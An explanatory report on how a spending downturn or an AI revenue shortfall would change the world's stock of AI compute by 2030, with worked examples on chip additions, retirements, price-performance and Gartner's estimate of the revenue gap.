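# How an Investment Downturn or Weak Demand Would Change the World's Stock of AI Compute by 2030

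## What the AI compute stock is and what forecasts for 2030 assume

AI systems run on specialized chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Developers use the chips to train models on large amounts of data and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. "Compute" means the processing power used for both, and the world's compute stock is the combined processing power of all the AI chips installed at a given date. Researchers forecast the stock because it affects how capable AI models can become and how many people can use them at once. Most of their forecasts for 2030 assume that buyers will keep paying for more chips.

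### Two units, and three numbers that are easy to confuse

Analysts measure the stock of AI compute in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method measures peak performance, and useful output can grow at a different rate. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while raw compute capacity grew 2.6x.

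The other unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, which is useful for planning power grids. Epoch AI adds up the maximum power draw of the chips alone, while a whole data center, with its servers, networking and cooling, draws roughly twice as much. The stock also grows more slowly in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that one H100-equivalent required 1.3 kilowatts of data center power in 2023 and projected 0.55 kilowatts for 2027. The choice of unit can also change a country's share of the stock. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, gives China 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

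The stock of AI compute and the amount added each year can grow at different rates. In Dean's projection for 2027, the stock starts the year at 40 million H100-equivalents, factories add 60 million, and the stock ends at 100 million, which is 2.5x growth. Additions grow 2.4x, from 25 million the year before to 60 million. The two rates are close here because both quantities have been growing fast for years, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The rates diverge as soon as spending changes. If factories had added only 25 million again in 2027, additions would not have grown at all, but the stock would still have risen by more than half.

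Epoch AI's figures cover chips that suppliers have delivered, some of which are not yet running in a data center. They exclude chips from smaller designers. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while the last two years of shipments make up most of the total. Most of its 90% confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the estimate.

### How large the stock is and how fast it grows

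In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed to run it at over 10 GW. Cuofano (2026), in the business newsletter *The State of AI Compute*, later gave a second-hand figure of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from roughly 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2024. The two totals are compatible because the January figure was a minimum and the stock Epoch AI tracks tripled during 2025.

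Growth since then has been a little slower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the compute in each quarter's chip sales has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in the surge of 2023. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant, and the dip may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in sales. Even so, one supplier of Google's chips shipped almost as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as the world's tracked stock held in early 2024, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026).

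Multiplying Cuofano's 21.3 million by Li's 2.6x gives roughly 55 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. This estimate is rough because the base figure is uncertain, but it is good enough to judge whether a forecast is too high or too low.

### Three baselines for 2030

In this report, a baseline is a forecast of the stock that includes no downturn. We use three baselines that differ in method. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extrapolates past trends. Dean's forecast, which he wrote for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the factories that make chips. Europe 2031's forecast builds on the AI Futures Project's work but projects slower growth toward the end of the decade.

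| Baseline | Forecast | What sets the pace | What it takes for granted about revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stock grows 2.3x a year to 2030 | Money | AI developers' revenue keeps growing about 3x a year |
| Dean | 100 million H100-equivalents and 62 GW by the end of 2027 | Chip supply: packaging and memory, later wafers | The leading developer's revenue grows about 3x a year |
| Europe 2031 | About 370 GW by 2031, from 30 GW at the start of 2026 | Chip supply: lithography machines | Buyers take every chip the factories can make |

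Epoch AI looks for a trend, asks what could break it before 2030, and extends it if nothing clearly will. Its researchers judged that obstacles in data, chip production and electrical power could all be overcome, but they could not settle whether investment would keep up. They argue that if AI developers keep tripling their revenue, they will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, which is about what the trend requires in hardware spending. The spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers also support the trend until at least 2028, they say. They concede that investors can put money in far ahead of any return, so even someone who correctly forecast AI's abilities could not be sure how much would get built.

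If the stock grew 2.3x a year from 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would reach about 1.4 billion by the end of 2030. The 2.3x rate comes from an Epoch AI count that covers only Nvidia chips, starting in 2019. A later Epoch AI count, which covers all the major designers since 2022, found 3.3x. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies the stock by 64 and the higher one by about 390. Recent growth of around 2.5x a year is much closer to the lower rate and would bring the stock to about 2 billion.

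*AI in 2030* puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at about 1.3x a year. At that rate, compute can grow 2.3x a year only if yearly spending on chips grows nearly 1.8x a year, or about seventeenfold in five years. S&P Global (2026) projects that infrastructure revenue from training and inference together will rise from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, not quite fourfold. With the same improvement in chips, the compute added in 2030 would be about 14 times the amount added in 2025, while the 2.3x trend requires 64 times. A spending forecast can therefore imply far less compute than the trend does, even if it includes no slump.

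Dean based his forecast on how many chips factories could make. He split growth in compute into better chips (1.35x a year) and more chips (1.65x a year), which multiply to a little over 2.2x a year. The 1.65x comes from two production steps: advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the making of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected raw capacity in each to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because the newer chips are harder to make. He derived spending and power from this growth in chip production. He projected that world spending on AI data centers would reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and that developers would have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars to justify it.

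So far Dean's forecast has proved a bit low. He predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, while the estimates above are 21 million and about 55 million. But he expected the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, to become the limit on chip output after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x. If chips kept improving at 1.35x, the stock would reach about 660 million at the end of 2030, roughly half of what Epoch AI's trend gives.

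According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project previously forecast 435 GW for 2030. The project has since lowered it to 300 GW, according to an earlier draft of Europe 2031's page. The draft extends the updated forecast by one year with a logistic curve, which levels off over time, to reach 373 GW in 2031. The agreement between these two baselines is therefore weak evidence, because one is largely built from the other.

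Europe 2031 describes yearly growth as having already slowed from 3.4x to about 2.2x and slowing further to 1.25x by 2031. The cause is limited capacity in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The forecast assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onward if all their capacity went to AI. It assumes that half does, which yields 390 to 430 GW, more than the 373 GW required.

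The half is the part to doubt. Enverus, an energy research company, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV work in 2025 and will use only about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would produce roughly 235 to 260 GW, and the stock would fall well short of 370. Enverus's own base case has AI chip production reaching 25 GW a year in 2030. That figure is a year's additions, and nobody should set it beside a stock of 300 GW, but it is still only about a third of the 70-odd gigawatts that Europe 2031 has the world adding between 2030 and 2031. (Lower published forecasts come up again with the downturn scenarios.)

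Figures in gigawatts and H100-equivalents are hard to compare across these sources. Europe 2031's starting point of 30 GW is about twice what Dean projected for the same date. If power per unit of compute keeps falling as Dean projects, 300 GW in 2030 would equal between 500 and 800 million H100-equivalents, depending on which starting point is used. Very roughly, forecasts that extend the trend reach 1.4 billion H100-equivalents, while those that treat chip manufacturing capacity as the limit reach half that or a little more.

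None of the three treats electricity as the binding limit. Epoch AI points to solar power with batteries and off-grid gas generators as ways around slow grid connections. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* is more cautious. It projects that electricity use at AI data centers will triple over its outlook period and that bottlenecks along the whole supply chain will make faster near-term growth less likely.

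For studying a downturn, what limits the growth of the compute stock matters more than its exact size. If money is the limit, every dollar that investors withhold reduces additions to the stock. If chip supply is the limit, buyers want more chips than factories can make, so demand could fall somewhat before any chips went unsold. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which suggests that this kind of excess demand existed in 2026. Nobody has measured its size well, and a forecast that assumes buyers will take every chip doesn't help estimate it.

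### Who pays

The hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers, pay the largest share of the cost. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. For most of the boom they paid out of operating cash flow, the cash generated by their ordinary business of advertising, software and cloud services. According to a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five companies' capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

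Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They have no advertising or software business to fund their purchases, so they buy chips largely with borrowed money and repay the loans from rental income. They own much less compute than the hyperscalers but depend far more on lenders.

AI developers mostly rent their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get most of theirs from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers fund this spending with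 revenue from customers who pay for their models, and investors cover the rest.

These are links in one chain, so adding the sums together would count some dollars twice. A business pays Anthropic for a model, Anthropic pays a cloud company for chips, and the cloud company uses that rent, other cash and perhaps a loan to buy the next batch. A signed lease also helps a neocloud borrow before anyone pays the rent, and the amounts already under contract are large. The chain is mostly American. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the confidence of American lenders and shareholders matters more than world financial conditions in general.

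Three kinds of financial trouble can affect AI investment. Weak revenue means customers pay less for AI than it takes to repay the investment, and this affects developers first. Tight credit means lenders charge more or refuse to lend, which hurts neoclouds most. Falling share prices make it more expensive for any company in the chain to raise money by selling stock, and they give shareholders a reason to press for less spending. These problems often worsen one another, but they don't always occur together. In autumn 2026, for example, AI borrowing dried up and technology shares fell sharply while the largest companies kept raising their capital expenditure.

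## How a cut in spending changes the stock and its growth rate

A cut in spending slows the growth of the compute stock long before it makes the stock smaller. Each year's chips join the ones already installed, so buyers can halve their orders and the stock will still grow. One identity covers every case:

*stock next year = stock this year − retirements + (chip spending × price-performance)*

Each year's additions to the stock equal chip spending multiplied by price-performance, which is the processing power that one dollar of chips buys. The stock shrinks only if additions fall below retirements, the chips that owners take out of service during the year. Additions can fall well below the previous year's, which would look like a collapse in chip sales, while the stock keeps growing quickly.

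Two recent years illustrate the identity. Epoch AI's price data imply that buyers spent about 1.6 times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2024, after inflation, and that each dollar bought 91% more performance, so additions grew 3.1x. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth at 2.7x, which is close given the uncertainty in both figures. A year earlier, spending roughly tripled and each dollar bought 23% more performance, which multiplies to 3.8x, while adding up Epoch AI's quarterly chip counts gives 4.1x. The methods share much of their sales data, so their agreement mostly shows that the calculations are consistent. Growth came mainly from higher spending in 2024, but in 2025 better chips contributed somewhat more than spending did.

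### A worked example

In this example, the stock is 100 at the end of 2026, after growing 2.2x that year. It therefore started the year at about 45, and additions were about 55. The 2.2x is the current growth rate in Europe 2031's forecast, and Dean's forecast of chip production implies about the same rate. The example also assumes that price-performance improves 1.4x a year and, for now, that no chips retire.

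If buyers spend the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, they get 1.4 times as much compute, so additions are 76. The same annual spending adds 107 in 2028, 150 in 2029 and 210 in 2030. If buyers instead halve their spending in 2027 and hold it there, each of these additions is half as large.

| End of year | Stock keeps growing 2.2x | Spending stays flat | Spending halves in 2027 and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
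| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 220 | 176 | 138 |
| 2028 | 484 | 283 | 192 |
| 2029 | 1,065 | 433 | 266 |
| 2030 | 2,343 | 642 | 371 |

If spending is halved for four years, the world still ends up with almost four times the compute it had at the start, but only about a sixth of what it would have had if the trend had continued.

Most of that gap comes from spending failing to grow rather than from the cut itself. Moving from the trend to flat spending lowers the 2030 stock by 1,700 units, and moving from flat to halved spending lowers it by another 271. The stock could therefore fall far short of the baseline even if spending never fell. To stay on the 2.2x path, buyers would have to multiply their chip spending by about 1.57 every year, or roughly sixfold by 2030. Epoch AI expected total AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.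 If the rest of capital expenditure rose in step with chips, a sixfold increase would take the total to nearly 6% of today's world output.

If spending stays flat, growth in additions slows immediately to 1.4x a year, the pace of price-performance improvement. Growth in the stock slows more gradually toward 1.4x, from 1.76x in 2027 to 1.61x in 2028, 1.53x in 2029 and 1.48x in 2030. It takes longer because the 2026 additions were so large compared with everything installed before them that even repeating them adds a lot. If spending halves, the stock's growth drops to about 1.4x at once and stays there. Additions fall by 30% in 2027, to 38, but almost return to their 2026 level in 2028, because two years of 1.4x improvement nearly cancel a halving.

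*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay about the largest systems for training AI models, estimates that their computing power was growing about 3.55x a year and argues that the rate will fall to 1.4x once funding stops rising. At that pace, the scaling it expects between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. That argument works for a single system that a developer buys new each time. The world's stock also includes chips from earlier years, so its growth would slow more gradually.

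The example is a little pessimistic, because the actual stock probably grew about 2.6x in 2026. At that rate, 62 of every 100 units would have been added that year, and the stock would reach about 710 units with flat spending and 410 with halved spending. If 100 units are 55 million H100-equivalents, the table's flat path ends at about 350 million and its halved path at about 200 million. Dean's forecast, extended to 2030, gives 660 million.

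### When the stock would actually shrink

Retirement changes these results less than one might expect, because old chips make up a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. Here it is enough to assume that every chip retires after four years, without examining how long owners actually keep chips running or why they switch them off.

Chips from 2023 then retire in 2027. In the example they amount to 5 units, while flat spending would add 76, so additions would have to fall 93% below the flat-spending level before the stock shrank. This assumes owners have already scrapped everything older than 2023. If they had kept all those older chips until 2027 and scrapped them that year too, a fall of 88% would be enough.

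The real stock is younger than the one in the example. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which omit a few chip designers, add up to about 0.3 million H100-equivalents of chips in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023. Even if all those chips went out of service in 2027, the loss would be about 3% of the 55 million installed. Flat spending would add around 47 million that year, so additions would have to fall about 97% below that level before the stock stopped growing.

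Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 chip, shows how quickly older chips can become a small share of total computing power while they are still running. At the end of 2022, Ampere chips supplied 87% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count of Nvidia hardware. Two years later their share was 21%, although their combined power had risen by about a tenth, because newer Hopper chips had added far more.

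Epoch AI ignores retirements, which is reasonable during a boom but becomes less so the longer a slump lasts. Chips from the boom years eventually retire, and spending by then may be too low to replace them. The table below gives the point at which the stock stops growing in each year, again assuming chips last four years.

| Year | Compute reaching the end of its life | Additions if spending stays flat | Spending below which the stock shrinks, as a share of 2026 spending |
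|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | 76 | 7% |
| 2028 | 11 | 107 | 11% |
| 2029 | 25 | 150 | 17% |
| 2030 | 55 | 210 | 26% |

The risk that the stock stops growing is highest in 2030, when the chips from the last boom year all retire. A cut in spending of about three-quarters from the 2026 level would then be enough to stop growth. If chips have shorter lives, a smaller cut is enough and the risk peaks sooner. With three-year lives, the boom chips retire in 2029, and growth would stop that year if spending fell to 36% of its 2026 level. With six-year lives, they retire in 2032, and spending would have to fall to 13% of its 2026 level.

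If buyers cut spending by 75% in 2027 and held it there, the stock would still not fall below its starting level of 100. With four-year chip lives, it would peak at about 138 in 2029 and slip to about 136 in 2030. The 2030 stock would be 271 with halved spending and 542 with flat spending, compared with 371 and 642 if no chips were retired. The difference is always 100 because every chip installed in 2026 or earlier would be retired by the end of 2030.

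A fall in chip sales would also take time to affect the stock of working chips, because buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. If all chip sales had stopped then, the compute in use could still have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds as owners installed the chips they had already received.

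### How solid is the 1.4x?

The 1.4x assumption is in the middle of the published estimates. *AI in 2030* uses about 1.3x a year, and *Slowdown After 2028* cites an older Epoch AI trend of 1.39x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 1.49x since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. Epoch AI calculated that figure by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so widely sold chips count for more. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 1.45x, which is a better match for companies' announced spending plans because those aren't adjusted for inflation either.

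Performance per dollar has improved at nearly the same rate over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is an improvement of roughly 1.5x a year over nine years.

The 1.45x figure is also consistent with recent growth in spending and additions. Additions have grown 2.5x a year, and dividing that by 1.45 leaves about 1.7x for spending. This matches hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which has been rising by about 70% a year. By this estimate, rising budgets account for a little over half of the growth in additions, measured in doublings, and better chips account for the rest.

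The table below shows how the 2030 stock depends on the assumption, with no retirements.

| Price-performance improves each year by | Stock in 2030, flat spending | Stock in 2030, halved spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 318 | 209 |
| 1.2x | 451 | 276 |
| 1.3x | 539 | 319 |
| 1.4x | 642 | 371 |
| 1.49x | 752 | 426 |

If buyers halved their spending and chips stopped improving entirely, the stock would still double in four years. The main reason is the size of the 2026 additions, since even half of them is more than a quarter of the whole stock. Better chips would make the stock grow faster, and they would become essential to growth once boom-year chips started to retire. With no improvement, halved spending and four-year chip lives, the stock would climb to 136 in 2029 and then fall by a fifth, to 109, in 2030.

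Price-performance improves in jumps, which an average rate hides. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The timing of jumps also matters, because an early one benefits every later purchase. With flat spending, two years of doubling and two years of 6% growth, the stock reaches about 900 by the end of 2030 if the doublings come first and about 590 if they come last, even though chips in 2030 are equally good in both cases. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin by autumn 2026, so a spending cut in 2027 could coincide with a jump, which would soften the cut's effect on the stock.

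These figures make the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves look like better value than they would at market prices. Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit a chip designer would normally charge an outside buyer. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.8 times as much compute per dollar as the average 2025 purchase. A shift toward in-house chips can therefore account for part of any measured improvement, even if no chip gets better.

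### What a slump would do to chip prices

The worked example assumes that price-performance keeps improving regardless of spending. In practice, a slump would affect price-performance and could make it better or worse.

Lower profit margins would increase the amount of compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75% on its AI chips, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to produce. If weak demand forced the margin down to 50%, the price would fall to $50, and each dollar of chip spending would buy twice as much. Halved spending would then buy as many chips as before, so the whole cut would come out of Nvidia's profit and the stock of compute would be unaffected.

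That is an extreme case, and the effect is much smaller for a whole data center, where chips are only part of the cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a Bernstein analyst's estimate that, at chip margins of around 50%, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more server racks. In the example, this would raise the halved-spending stock in 2030 from 371 to about 420. Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a larger effect. One thought that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear by 2030, making data centers built with its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. The reply was that even a 60% reduction would be worth less than three years of ordinary progress at 1.4x a year. The gain would also happen only once, since margins can't keep falling after they reach zero.

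There is little evidence on how quickly Nvidia would cut prices in a slump. The H100 prices that Epoch AI uses fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a modest drop given that the chip's successor was replacing it. But demand was strong throughout, so this is weak evidence about a slump. Nvidia could also make fewer chips to keep its price up, in which case additions to the stock would fall along with spending.

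More expensive memory has the opposite effect. High-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The effect on the stock depends on how chip designers set prices. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for about $37,000, so its memory costs perhaps $4,000. If memory doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip would become 11% more expensive, and the 2030 stock under flat spending would be about 590 instead of 642. If Nvidia instead kept the same percentage margin, the chip's price would rise by 63% and the stock would reach only about 430.

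Chip sellers seem unlikely to pass on the full increase in memory prices when buyers are cutting orders. A slump would probably also lower memory prices, since AI chips are the main use for this kind of memory. High memory prices are a bigger threat if spending stops growing during a boom while shortages persist. They also matter more for in-house chips, because the designers pay close to production cost and have less margin to absorb an increase.

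A long slump could also delay better chips, if designers cut research or postponed new generations. This may be the most important long-run risk to price-performance, but it matters less for 2030 because designers begin work on a chip years before it ships.

### Chip spending and capital expenditure

The identity uses chip spending, but companies report capital expenditure, which includes much more than chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, such as buildings, land and electrical equipment. The hardware figure includes servers and networking as well as chips. An eight-chip H100 server, for example, sold for about 38% more than the chips inside it. Chips alone are therefore about half of the data center's total cost.

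Buildings do not get cheaper in the way chips do, but each building holds more compute as chips use less power for the same work. Dean's figures for power per H100-equivalent imply that this efficiency improves about 1.24x a year. If hardware costs per unit of compute improve 1.4x a year and the other costs improve 1.24x, a dollar of capital expenditure buys about 1.34x as much compute each year. Flat capital expenditure would then take the stock to about 580 in 2030, compared with 642 if spending on chips alone stayed flat. The estimate of 580 may be slightly too low, because *Slowdown After 2028* compared the full cost of training systems built with H100s and with Blackwell chips and found an improvement of 1.42x a year.

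A cut in capital expenditure can also fall unevenly on construction and hardware. Suppose a company halves its total budget for 2027. If it stops all construction and spends the remaining money on hardware for buildings it already has, its hardware spending falls by only 27%. If it has to finish buildings it has started and makes the whole cut in hardware, its hardware spending falls by 73%. If every buyer did the same, the world's stock would grow 56% in 2027 in the first case and 20% in the second, compared with 38% if both kinds of spending halved.

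Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, so a company that stops building in 2027 could run short of space in 2029. Additions to the stock of compute would then stay low for a while even if funding for chips had recovered.

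## What happens if AI revenue falls short

The most direct reason for buyers to cut chip spending would be a demand shortfall, meaning AI revenue too low to repay the investment behind it. People often confuse a shortfall with low usage, falling prices or slow productivity gains. A shortfall can occur even when every chip is busy, if companies charge too little to recover their costs. AI developers charge mostly by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, and a falling price per token reduces revenue only if customers don't buy enough extra tokens to make up for it. Revenue can also be high while productivity gains are slow, because businesses can pay for AI for years before it makes them measurably more efficient.

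Productivity matters more in the long run, since customers who find no benefit in AI will eventually stop paying for it. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports a Bank of England finding that AI had added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. AI revenue multiplied over the same period, so small productivity gains have not yet held back spending.

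AI revenue can fall short even if AI grows fast. In Harvard's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, the business professor Andy Wu points out that companies can be unable to cover their debts if that growth is slower than they had hoped.

### Gartner's estimate

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published a widely reported estimate of the shortfall in October. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, sets out the argument:

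- AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030.
- To cover that spending and its financing costs and earn a 12% return, data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030.
- Business and consumer AI revenue from those data centers will come to $3.6 trillion at most.
- The equipment loses value quickly, so owners who earn too little on it will almost certainly have to take impairments, which are accounting write-downs of assets that will earn less than expected.

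Gartner concludes that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. This figure assumes companies keep spending at their current pace. If they reacted to weak revenue by building less, they would have less to write down, and the world would have less compute. A write-down does not take chips out of use, so a revenue shortfall would affect the compute stock mainly through the orders companies stopped placing.

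Gartner forecasts far less spending than the trend in compute requires. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects annual spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, which implies growth of about 17% a year. To keep the stock growing 2.2x a year, spending would have to grow 57% a year and total roughly $14 trillion from 2027 to 2030, compared with $6 trillion on Gartner's path. In the earlier worked example, Gartner's path would take the stock from 100 to about 970 in 2030, compared with 642 for flat spending and 2,343 for the trend. So if customers can't repay even Gartner's $7 trillion, forecasts that extend the trend to 2030 look much too high.

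Some investors already expect less spending than Gartner does. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who suggested in November that data center spending through 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion rather than $7 trillion. Spread evenly over four years, that would keep annual spending at its 2026 level or reduce it by up to a quarter.

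### Which revenue, what return and by when

Gartner's revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Hong reports that Gartner expects total revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, with companies booking no more than 30% of it against the capital investment. That would be at most about $1.3 trillion, far below the $3.6 trillion in the headline comparison. Gartner also predicts that companies that own significant AI infrastructure will earn less than half of AI revenue. If only those companies' sales count, the gap is wider than the $4.9 trillion that Hong reports.

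AI companies without their own data centers pay much of their revenue to companies that have them. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expenses of $34.5 billion, more than half of them for computing and infrastructure. For every dollar that customers paid Anthropic, it spent at least 50 cents on compute, most of it rented. Estimates of what data center owners earn have to include that rent.

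Gartner's forecast for rented AI infrastructure looks low for the same reason. Gibson reports that Gartner expects this spending to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their costs before current chips are obsolete. Yet in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were spending on compute at a rate of about $90 billion a year. Either Gartner's category leaves out much of what AI developers rent, or the forecast was already too low when Gartner published it.

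Gartner's count probably also misses revenue that AI brings to older businesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that Meta's data centers mainly support Meta's own applications. If better recommendations sell more advertising, Meta's chips earn money that no one would record as AI revenue. Nobody outside companies like Meta can say how much revenue the count misses this way.

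The 12% return is an assumption about what investors will demand, and a company that sees AI as essential to its future may accept less. But on Gartner's figures, a lower return would make only a moderate difference, because financing costs and the return together account for about $1.5 trillion of the required $8.5 trillion. Without them, revenue would still fall $3.4 trillion short of the spending.

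The cut-off at 2030 makes a much bigger difference. With spending growing 17% a year, about half of the $7 trillion is spent in 2029 and 2030, and the equipment it buys would still have most of its working life left at the end of 2030. A rough calculation assumes that all equipment lasts five years and earns the same amount each year, and includes the roughly $500 billion that Gartner's figures imply for 2025. On that basis, owners would need about $5 trillion by the end of 2030 to be on course for a 12% return, which shrinks the gap from $4.9 trillion to about $1.4 trillion. With no return, they would need about $3.6 trillion, the same as Gartner's upper limit for revenue. Revenue at that limit would therefore cover only the wear on the equipment, leaving nothing for investors, lenders or the electricity bill.

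Revenue would still fall short, and the smaller gap depends on strong sales after 2030. In this calculation, owners would need about $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2031 alone from equipment they had already bought. Gartner does not expect the 12% return before the end of 2032, which suggests that it expects the revenue to come late rather than never. Because the equipment wears out in about five years, late revenue can be almost as bad as none.

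The consulting firm Bain estimates that even more revenue would be needed. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports Bain's view that infrastructure spending could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and that the market for AI services would have to exceed $6 trillion a year to pay for it. That is four dollars of sales for each dollar of spending, compared with about $1.20 in Gartner's estimate. The estimates probably differ because Bain measures the whole market for AI services and Gartner only the part that reaches data center owners. They therefore can't be averaged, although both imply a large shortfall.

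### What companies earned in autumn 2026

The latest results show little sign of weak demand for compute. Amazon (2026) reported the fastest growth in nearly five years at its cloud unit, AWS. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) covers Microsoft and Alphabet, and the table adds figures from Thoelcke and MarketWatch.

| Business | Quarterly revenue | Growth over a year |
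|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Not given | 48% |
| Google Cloud | Not given | More than 100% |
| Amazon Web Services | $46 billion | 39% |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | $7.4 billion | 121% |
| CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | 168% |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 1,127% |

Cloud companies also said they could have sold more. Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply", and CoreWeave's chief executive said CoreWeave was "largely sold out through 2027". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it and predicted 40% growth at AWS in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

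Prices are better evidence of demand than sellers' claims, since sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Thoelcke reports that prices for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter at CoreWeave. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Customers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips if new ones were easy to get.

Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, reached a similarly favorable result in January 2026 by looking at the income of data centers. They calculated that, at current prices and usage, new AI data centers could soon produce services worth about as much as the investment in them. They also warned that short replacement cycles and uncertain demand could create risks later. Their calculation and Gartner's can both be right, because some of the rent that data centers earn today comes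 from investors in AI developers rather than from people who use AI.

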